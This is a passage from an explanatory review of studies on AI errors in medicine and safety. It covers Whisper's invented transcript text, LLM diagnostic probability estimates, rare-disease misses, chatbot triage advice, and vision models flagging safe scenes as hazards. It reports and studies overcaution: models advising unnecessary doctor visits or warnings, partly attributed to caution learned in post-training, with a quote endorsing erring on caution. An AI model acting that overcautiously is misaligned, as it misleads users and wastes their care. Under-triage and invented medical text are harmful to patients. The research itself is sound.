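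The speech evidence supports the idea that a model without information falls back on its training text, but gives little support to the idea that this makes its inventions alarming. Some inventions are violent, but these are a small part of the output. In Koenecke and colleagues' two runs, the 19% amounts to about 60 of 26,280 transcripts.

### Stopping the inventions

The simplest remedy is to run a speech detector first and send Whisper only the parts where someone is talking. In one of the Kraków group's 2025 tests, this reduced the rate of detected inventions from about 21% to 0.2%. Deleting known stock phrases afterwards is less reliable, because it misses new inventions and can remove a "thank you" that someone really said.

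Several groups have instead looked inside Whisper. Borodin and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate speech from non-speech almost perfectly using the decoder's internal numbers. The model therefore has information about whether anyone is speaking, but the usual way of choosing words doesn't use it well. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise which collection a clip came from. Aparin and colleagues found similar information in the encoder, and by adjusting it they reduced how often large-v3 invented text for non-speech clips from 86.88% to 27.33%.

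In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (September 2026), Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reported larger reductions by editing the decoder. They compared the decoder's internal numbers on noise clips that produced text with those on noise clips that didn't, identified the few directions in which the two differed most, and removed those directions while Whisper was running. Across three sizes of Whisper, the average rate of invention fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. When they made the edit only if Whisper already gave some probability to there being no speech, the rate was 3.74%. The table gives their results for large-v3. The first column is averaged over three collections of sounds, and the other two are from clearly read audiobooks.

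| Method | Non-speech clips with invented text | Word error rate on speech | Real speech rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified Whisper | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Separate speech detector | 5.24% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Edit only when silence seems possible | 4.09% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Edit always | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The speech detector looks like the better choice for most purposes, since it removes nearly as many inventions as the selective edit without losing any real speech. Suppressing text inside the model can work especially badly for people whose speech Whisper already transcribes poorly. On a small Whisper model, one of Borodin and colleagues' edits cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 91.7% to 3.3%, but it also left 38.7% of clips of accented speech blank.

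Zolkepli found the same trade-off with retraining. A Malay version of Whisper whose training included noise paired with empty transcripts wrote words on only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of stock phrases when a voice spoke them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained large-v3 both on noise with empty transcripts and on synthetic voices saying things like "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Changing which text is paired with which sounds in training evidently changes what the model invents.

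Some invented text has little to do with the training data. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and *Beyond Transcription* (2025) traced this largely to one of the decoder's 640 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input affect each word.

### Newer models and medical use

Whisper improved soon after the 2023 tests. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 problem segments that December, only 12 still produced inventions. They found none when they ran the same segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. That comparison favors Whisper's competitors, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and a different model may fail on different recordings.

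OpenAI has since released other transcription models. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* reported that a December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced 89% fewer hallucinations than OpenAI's original Whisper service. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) offered Whisper's users two further replacements. The Decoder listed word error rates of 2.3% for ElevenLabs and 2.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both ahead of OpenAI. In September, Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-2, which it ranks above all of them. A low word error rate doesn't rule out alarming inventions, because an invented "okay" and an invented "killed" each count as one error.

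Invented text matters most where people act on the transcript. OpenAI advises against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but an Associated Press investigation in 2024 found that hospitals were using tools built on it to transcribe consultations. According to The Decoder's summary, one researcher told the AP that he had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts, and a developer reported it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts.

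Those figures need not conflict with the much lower rate Koenecke and colleagues found, because longer recordings have more chances for an error. About 1.2% of their transcripts contained an invention, and each transcript covered about 10 seconds of audio. If errors were independent, a 10-minute recording would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one, and an hour-long recording about a 99% chance. This comparison is only rough, because real errors cluster in difficult recordings and the people who contacted or spoke to the AP may have had unusually bad experiences.

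A false entry in a patient's notes can be dangerous without sounding dramatic. Koenecke and colleagues warn that invented text could add drugs that nobody prescribed. An invented "no" to a question about allergies could be worse than an invented stabbing, because a doctor would probably notice the stabbing.

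## Diagnosis: rare and severe diseases

A doctor is less likely to notice an invented diagnosis than an invented stabbing, because patients' notes are full of diagnoses. The argument that invented answers lean toward the alarming also looks unusually strong in medicine, because doctors publish case reports, which are articles about single patients who surprised them.

### How case reports could mislead a model

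A case report covers one patient's symptoms, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Few journals want reports of common illnesses, such as an ordinary chest infection. Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025), in *CUPCase*, describe case reports as highlighting unique or rare conditions, treatments or outcomes, and value them for including things that textbooks and clinical trials miss. However, Joseph Alpert, as editor of the American Journal of Medicine, told The Scientist that reports of conditions most doctors will never see are of "limited benefit".

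*Clinical research quo vadis?* counted study designs in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Case reports still made up 33.6% of the total in 2009, down from 49.8% in 1990. They are short, so their share of the words is probably smaller, and a pretraining corpus also contains textbooks, health websites and forum posts about colds. The share of case reports in the text that leading models learn from isn't public.

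To see how they could affect a diagnosis, it helps to know how doctors are supposed to combine a base rate with a test result. The rule uses odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a test result is in someone with the disease than in someone without it. If a skewed corpus makes the starting odds 20 times too high, the final odds will also be 20 times too high, even if the model uses the correct likelihood ratio.

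*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) provides realistic numbers for a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors for breast cancer. Her chance of having it is 0.2% to 0.3%, and the likelihood ratio for a positive mammogram is between 13 and 33. If we take 0.25% as her starting chance and 20 as the ratio, a positive result raises her chance to about 5%. The same result would raise it to 51% if her starting chance were 5%.

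### Doctors overestimate disease too

The second calculation comes close to what clinicians believe. Morgan and colleagues surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose median estimate for this woman was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive result. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put similar questions to 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The physicians' median estimate for breast cancer was 10% before the test and still 10% after a negative result. For cervical cancer, their median estimate before the test was 5%, but the correct answer was 0.01%.

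In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) ran each case from the American survey 100 times through GPT-4. The table compares median answers with the ranges the evidence supports.

| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
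| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after positive test | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after positive test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| Urinary infection, after positive test | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |

GPT-4 also overestimated the probability of all four diseases after a negative test. Of its 12 medians for these cases, 10 were too high and two were within the range. Its estimates therefore leaned toward disease, but the clinicians' medians were too high all 12 times, usually by a larger margin.

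GPT-4 was less accurate than the clinicians only on the urinary case, a man with foul-smelling urine and no pain. He had bacteria in his urine that were causing no illness, but the question called this a urinary tract infection. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the label, while some of the clinicians didn't.

In the heart case, GPT-4 made a different error: it gave too much weight to the test result. Its median estimate of the probability of disease was a reasonable 3% before the stress test, but rose to 69% after a positive result. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, when the true ratio is between 2 and 2.7. Training on a corpus with every disease in its correct proportion would not have prevented this error, because the estimate before the test was already reasonable.

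The survey's last question, which supplied the base rate, was about the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 50 healthy people test positive for every sick person, so the answer is about 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, and the clinicians' was 95% in both countries.

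These results don't fit the case-report explanation very well, because GPT-4 did better on breast cancer than on urinary infections, which are very common. It may have learned to overestimate disease in general from clinicians' writing, or from textbook examples, in which a patient with the symptoms of pneumonia nearly always has pneumonia. Both clinicians' overestimates and the unusual cases that journals tend to publish may influence a model, and five questions to a 2023 model aren't enough to separate the two effects.

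### The probability of a word

Another way to get an estimate from a model is to ask it whether a patient has a disease and look at the probability it gives to "yes", as Plečko and colleagues did with marijuana use. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tried this with the hospital records of 660 patients and two older open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. Expert physicians had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%.

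The probabilities derived from "yes" and "no" all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. They were too low for sepsis, about twice as high as they should have been for irregular heartbeat, and three times as high for heart failure. A model that gives every patient the same probability will overestimate every disease whose actual rate is lower. Researchers who tested it only on rare diseases would seem to find a skew toward alarming answers, when the model just doesn't distinguish between patients.

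Gao and colleagues also asked the models to state a percentage. For heart failure, the average gap between Llama 3's percentages and the actual rates was 77 percentage points. Only 11% of patients were affected, so most of that gap must come from overestimates. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the prompt, the gap fell to 1 point. We can't infer much about what the model learned from its corpus from such unstable estimates. The template that turned the records into text also described the patients as "getting worse", which may have made serious illness seem more likely.

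### Which patients get which disease

One study, *Cross-Care*, makes the full three-way comparison between training text, models and real-world statistics. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial groups and genders in The Pile, an open corpus of 825 gigabytes. They then measured the probability that models trained only on The Pile assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For 15 of the diseases, they could compare both results with US health statistics.

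For each disease, they ranked the groups by corpus, by model and by real prevalence, then scored the agreement between rankings from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Agreement between the models and real prevalence was close to 0. The models usually agreed better with the corpus, but not closely. Indigenous people ranked second from last in the corpus for 86 of the 89 diseases, while Hispanic people nearly always held that position in the models' rankings. None of the other models, including post-trained versions of Llama 3, scored above 0.35 against real prevalence.

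So even with access to the corpus, simple counts didn't predict the models' answers well. The counts are rough, since a mention of white blood cells counts as a mention of white people. More importantly for the hypothesis, *Cross-Care* ranks groups of people within each disease and doesn't test whether models overestimate how common lupus is.

Other studies have asked models to invent patients. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. They had the two models invent 36,000 patients with 18 conditions and compared them with US statistics. o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points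 and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in the earlier study.

In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 chose patients by recalling that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving figures. Even when such a statement is true, relying on it can produce a very unrepresentative sample. Suppose a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 10% of the population. That group accounts for 25% of patients, so a model that always picks a patient from it leaves out the other 75%.

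The models also exaggerated the majority gender's share of patients for most conditions. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 made up were men, compared with about half of real patients. Its successor, GPT-4o, did somewhat better across the study's 15 conditions.

Docking and colleagues suggest that models may produce a typical case rather than a representative sample. In diagnosis, this would work against a skew toward alarming answers, since the typical cause of a headache is harmless.

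### Rare diseases that models miss

Models often do poorly at diagnosing patients who have a rare disease, whereas we might expect them to do well if they named rare diseases too readily. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, combined 15 studies covering 39,529 cases and found that the systems put the right disease first 43.3% of the time. The figure was 52.0% on a collection called RareBench but 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, where just over half of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. Nguyen and colleagues rated all the results at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases may have been in the models' training text, which would make the models look better than they are.

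*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) splits cases from the Phenopacket Store by how common the disease is. The table shows how often several systems ranked the right disease first. An "ultra-rare" disease affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
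| Matching program, no language model | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The matching program compares a patient's findings with a catalogue of disease profiles. Its score on ultra-rare diseases suggests that the findings often contained enough information for a diagnosis, but that score fell to 5.2% under a stricter check for overlap between the catalogue and the test cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 22.4% with reasoning turned on, but it returned no answer for some of the harder cases.

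Several papers attribute such failures to training text that biases models toward common diseases, the reverse of the hypothesized lean toward dramatic answers. *MoBayes* (2026) found that a language model acting as a doctor did much worse as diseases got rarer, and argues that models assign too much probability to diseases mentioned more often in medical text. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) similarly reports that models tend to propose diagnoses over-represented in their training data. But when Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, performance was still worse on the rarer ones. They had too few such pairs to rule out the training text as the cause.

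Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, looked at why models miss a rare disease. They gave four Chinese models from early 2025 the histories of 28 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage. The models' first-choice diagnosis was right for 82% to 89% of the lung patients but only 7% to 36% of the polychondritis patients. When given the test results, the models got 25% to 79% of the polychondritis cases right.

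Wang and colleagues identified 61 errors in the rare cases. In nine of them, a model chose a common disease even though it had recognised clues to the rare one, so this preference for common diseases explains only a small share of the errors. In 21, the model ignored evidence against its diagnosis, such as a negative test.

Tests on hospital records also go against the hypothesis. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested models on rare diseases in real clinical notes and found that they did far worse than earlier work had suggested. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models whether intensive-care patients had particular diseases and reported a bias toward saying no. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, recognised 36% of the patients who had the disease and correctly ruled it out in 80% of those who didn't. The models may have missed some cases because they saw only the first 24 hours of measurements,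 while the diagnoses were for the whole stay.

### Too many rare diagnoses, and the wrong ones

A model can diagnose rare diseases too often and still miss most of the real cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and a model diagnoses a rare disease in 50 patients but is right about only two of them. It has diagnosed rare diseases five times as often as they occur, and missed the correct diagnosis for eight of the 10 patients who had one. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, so suspecting that a patient has one is much easier than identifying which one.

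Case reports could produce this combination. If doctors again write up half of the rare cases and 1 in 1,000 of the common ones, a common disease with 100,000 patients gets 100 reports and a rare one with 10 patients gets five. The rare disease's share of the reports is almost 500 times its share of the patients, yet a model has only five reports from which to learn what the disease looks like. Jiang's and Nguyen's results are therefore compatible with a skew toward rare diseases in general, but they provide no evidence of one.

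A model biased toward saying no can still diagnose a rare disease too often. If Llama 3.3 kept its *SUP-MIMIC* error rates in 1,000 patients of whom 10 had a disease, it would find about four of the 10 and wrongly diagnose about 200 of the others, so it would report the disease about 20 times as often as it occurs. That ratio would probably be lower for ordinary patients, because Yu and colleagues deliberately included patients who resembled those with the disease.

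The direction of error can also differ between related conditions. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with mental health professionals on first-person accounts from people with and without personality disorders. The models tended to overdiagnose borderline personality disorder and to miss the vast majority of cases of narcissistic personality disorder.

### False diagnoses in ordinary patients

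The rare-disease tests can't detect false alarms, because every patient in them has a rare disease. A model that suspected a rare disease in everyone would not score any lower for it. The same is true of much of *CUPCase*, which turns 3,562 published case reports into test questions. If developers train or choose models to do well on such tests, they could reward a habit of expecting unusual diagnoses. A user who describes a headache in the style of a case report might also prompt that habit, since unusual diagnoses usually follow such text. These are guesses, but researchers could test them by giving models the same symptoms in a case report's style and in a patient's own words.

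The clearest overestimates of severity come from a narrower task, rating premature babies' risk of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *Affective-ROPTester* (2025), Qwen-2.5 correctly rated 92.59% of the high-risk babies but only 5.36% of the low-risk ones, and GPT-4o rated 92.79% of the medium-risk babies as high-risk. *Affective-ROPTester* suggests that the models were too strict. The bias shrank considerably when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or included worked examples, although the training text was the same. Caution or the wording of the prompt therefore seems at least as likely a cause as the training text. The same question about causes arises when models advise people how urgently to seek care.

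*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* describes an early experiment on false diagnoses in written records. Researchers had GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, write medical reports on 200 patients, changing only the patient's race. They found biased changes to patient information in 16 of the reports and significant differences in diagnosis in 21. In some kinds of case, GPT-3.5 tended to predict more severe diseases for Black patients. The experiment shows that a model can add false severity to a report, but not how often this happens in hospital records today.

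GPT-3.5 also invented a safari trip to South Africa for Black male patients. This detail isn't alarming in itself, but a doctor who read it in the notes of a patient with a fever would have good reason to test for malaria.

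## Triage: how urgent a model says a problem is

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A chatbot that tells someone with a headache to go to hospital today is making a judgment, which, unlike the invented safari trip, may contain no false statement of fact. Triage is still useful for testing whether models lean toward alarm, because doctors can agree beforehand on the right advice for a written case. Researchers can then count how often a model advises more urgent care than the case needs (over-triage) or less urgent care (under-triage).

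### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that answers the public's health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which tested the feature on 60 short descriptions of patients. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. They tested each description with 16 combinations of these factors, collecting 960 responses.

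Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. For half of the descriptions, they considered only one urgency level correct, and the table shows how ChatGPT Health did on those.

| Correct advice | Descriptions | Correct responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

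For patients who could have stayed at home, 64.8% of the responses were too urgent. Most of these suggested a scheduled visit to a doctor, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. For the emergencies, 51.6% of the responses were not urgent enough, and all of those advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The figure for emergencies comes from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health's explanations included the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient.

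Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret the results as a pull toward the middle of the scale, and suggest that the training data may contain too few very mild and very severe cases. This is the opposite of the hypothesis that text contains too many severe cases, but both could be partly right. Medical writing may describe many dramatic strokes but few asthma attacks at the stage where the patient can still talk, and few sore throats that got better at home. The researchers didn't examine the training data, so their explanation is a guess.

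Part of the pattern comes from the scale, because the urgency of an emergency can only be underestimated and that of a case suited to staying at home can only be overestimated. Even random errors would therefore look like a pull toward the middle. The other 30 descriptions are more informative, and they are evidence against a general lean toward alarm. Physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels for these, and ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 60.8% of the time. That rose to 72.7% when the choice was between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department.

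In ordinary use, though, false alarms could greatly outnumber missed emergencies. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, of whom 10 have an emergency and 990 could stay at home. At the rates in the table, ChatGPT Health would miss about five emergencies and send about 640 people to a doctor unnecessarily.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompts required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and didn't allow it to ask questions. In a real conversation, it could ask an asthma patient how well the inhaler was working.

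*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the same 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompts, the models' advice was acceptable 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions of the cases. In the four emergency cases, 17% of the models' responses under-triaged the patient. The under-triage rate was 21% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and asked for a single letter, and 50% when the models could answer the rewritten cases in their own words.

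That 50% is less worrying than it looks. All the misses fell in the 24-to-48-hour category, and the answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The language models that graded the answers were instructed to score only the main recommendation. A physician who reviewed two of these answers judged both safe and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department.

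The format can also push the result the other way. On another asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. The retest casts doubt on the 51.6% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since it tested other models and used only one of the 16 variants of each description.

Letting people chat normally doesn't guarantee good advice either. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford experiment in which volunteers consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. Only 43% of them then made the right decision about what to do next. One volunteer wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot recommended the emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin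 and staying at home. OpenAI responded that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems.

In the borderline cases in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, the share of responses in which the advice shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when friends or family played down the symptoms. Just over half of all the shifts were toward less urgent care.

### Real patients and newer models

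A much larger study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models the age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs of 39,375 emergency patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. It compared the models' ratings with those of the hospital's physicians on a five-level scale of urgency. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, with differences ranging from 0.15 levels for GPT-5 Instant to 0.74 for Grok 4.

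The models also predicted which patients the hospital would admit, and their errors went in different directions. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of the patients whom the physicians admitted, but would also have admitted about 43% of the others. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients. GPT-5 Thinking also missed more admissions than it wrongly added. Both versions of GPT-5 rated patients as too urgent on average, yet would have sent too many of them home. A general tendency to expect the worst should have led them to overestimate both urgency and admissions.

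The physicians' decisions are an imperfect standard, because the study didn't follow what happened to the patients afterwards. The physicians could also see the patients, while the models had only a short text, and more caution may be reasonable with less information.

Newer models made fewer errors in a test on breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (July 2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three models 150 questions in patients' words and let them answer freely. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

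| Model | Over-triage | Under-triage | Under-triage of high-risk cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

ChatGPT-5.5 over-triaged and under-triaged about equally often, and the other two models under-triaged more than they over-triaged. But a third of the questions described emergencies, because the researchers wanted equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk cases. Everyday use involves fewer emergencies, so under-triage would make up a smaller share of the errors there.

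*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models in Chinese on 50 urological cases. The models recognised 93% to 100% of the emergencies and sent no more than 4% of the other cases to an emergency department. They did worse with patients who could stay at home, giving the right advice 52% to 88% of the time and sending nearly all the rest to a routine appointment. Like ChatGPT Health, they tended to recommend an unnecessary appointment rather than an unnecessary trip to hospital, but they missed very few emergencies.

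A model's stated confidence is little help in finding triage errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbot rated its confidence as high in all 23.

### What test results change

When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and vital signs to the cases that needed no doctor, over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. One of these patients was a 24-year-old with a sore throat and a very mild fever. Without test results, ChatGPT Health over-triaged him in 13 of 16 responses, usually because he might have strep, a bacterial infection. When the case included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, all 16 responses told him to stay at home.

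We can explain this without assuming that the chatbot misjudges how common strep is. Suppose 10% of patients with these symptoms have strep, and the likelihood ratio for a negative test is 0.1. A negative result then lowers the probability to about 1%. A chatbot that sent patients to a doctor whenever the probability exceeded 5% would send every untested patient with these symptoms and none of those who tested negative.

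Some of the advice that the study counted as over-triage may also have been reasonable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the symptoms-only descriptions are the full descriptions with the findings removed and the same answer still marked as correct. If a patient hasn't been tested for strep, seeing a doctor for a test is sensible.

Test results can also be falsely reassuring. Adding them to the emergency cases raised under-triage from 46.9% to 56.2%, although the difference could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the patient with ketoacidosis when given only his symptoms, but it did in 5 of 16 responses when also given his laboratory results. In one explanation, it described his potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring.

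The same thing happened with a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 responses when the case included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

In the retest, adding clinical data to the descriptions reduced both under-triage and over-triage when the models wrote freely. The graders, who scored every answer twice, recorded 103 under-triage and 94 over-triage judgments for the symptoms-only descriptions, compared with 34 and 76 for the descriptions with data.

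Chatbots may soon have such information more often. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. This could prevent some false alarms, but the records of someone who has just fallen ill may not yet include the relevant test result.

### What "rare" and "common" mean

A model can also make a risk sound larger or smaller when it explains a word like "rare". The European Commission's guidance on drug labels defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. Most patients don't know this and assume much higher numbers. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, expected models to do the same, because models learn from ordinary people's writing. In March 2025, they asked four models, all since replaced,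 to put numbers on ten such words. The table compares the models' average answers with the guidance and with the average from earlier studies of people.

| Word | Official meaning | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |

A patient who asked one of these models about a "rare" side effect could therefore get a number at least 42 times too high. The models' averages for "common" ranged from 16.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 65.5% for Gemini 2.0.

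This seems to come from the training text, but it has little to do with the drama in that text. In everyday English, something that happens to 5% of people isn't common, so a model that has learned ordinary usage will misread "common" on a drug label. The models' numbers for these three words were also lower than people's, so their answers would reduce many patients' estimates. Giving patients the actual frequency works better than relying on either interpretation. According to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, patients taking statins estimated the risk of a side effect at 18.0% when they read that it was "rare", but at 2.1% when they saw the equivalent number.

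Jackson and colleagues also worded some questions anxiously, which multiplied the odds that a model would give no number by 4.6 and made answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Asking about a more severe condition multiplied those odds by 3.3. When the researchers required a number, anxious wording or severity significantly changed it for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. The main results don't show whether the numbers mostly rose or fell, so they aren't evidence that anxious patients get more alarming estimates.

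Patients' anxiety can affect the style of newer models' answers too. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three models on questions from patients with an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel in the brain. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of its answers to patients who feared that the aneurysm would burst, compared with 40% for patients who feared the treatment. It also became much less likely to begin with its recommendation. GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy in either case and used fewer hedging words with patients who feared a burst.

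### Safe scenes that look like emergencies

To test whether a model that accepts pictures raises false alarms, researchers can pair a dangerous scene with a harmless one that resembles it. Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, made 100 such pairs covering medical emergencies, accidents and natural disasters. They asked 17 models to identify any risk in the scenes and then say how to respond. They describe the result as an "overreaction problem", in which models treat safe scenes as emergencies.

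A later paper, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), traced how this can happen using 355 purpose-made pairs of construction-site pictures. In each pair, the same worker was close to an excavator in one picture and well away from it in the other. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to say whether the scene was hazardous. When the worker was far away, Qwen wrongly flagged 74% of the pictures and InternVL wrongly flagged all of them.

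The models hadn't simply failed to see the distance. In most pairs they gave the closer worker a higher danger score, and Zhou could usually recover the worker's position from their internal numbers. Zhou describes the score as roughly

danger score = starting level + effect of being close

where a positive score means "hazard". The starting level was so high that most or all of the distant workers were above zero as well. When Zhou removed the worker from the picture, Qwen's rate of hazard warnings fell to 11%, so the high level came largely from having a worker and an excavator in the same picture. Using Qwen's internal information about distance to adjust its decision raised the share of safe pictures it cleared from 36% to 58%, without missing more hazards.

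Zhou suggests that the starting level was high because the models had learned to associate workers near machinery with danger. This explanation resembles the earlier finding that base models favour words that suit the topic. It would also fit the corpus hypothesis, since people have more reason to write about an excavator and a worker when there has been an accident. But Zhou didn't examine the training data, and both models had been through post-training, which could also have raised the starting level.

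Making a model warn more readily doesn't make it better at recognising danger. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether models could warn of risks in videos at the right moment. The models that gave more correct warnings generally also gave more false alarms, and none correctly warned of the risk in more than 20% of the videos.

### Corpus or caution

If over-triage comes from the training data, it should be worst for conditions that people write about a lot. A model would flag possible meningitis in too many headache cases, but there would be no particular reason for it to overstate the urgency of complaints that people rarely write about. It should also overestimate the probability of the serious condition when asked for a number, and the base model should make the same error.

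If the cause is caution learned in post-training, the model should also recommend seeing a doctor too often for undramatic complaints. It could do this even while correctly estimating the probability of serious illness, and should do it less when given information that makes serious illness less likely. The base model should do it less or not at all.

Most of the over-triage in these studies looks more like caution than a preference for drama. A sore throat is not a dramatic complaint, and the usual error was to send someone to a doctor, not to an emergency department. Developers also have good reason to prefer this error. Thomas Schenk, chief medical officer at the care management company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that health chatbots "need to err on the side of caution".

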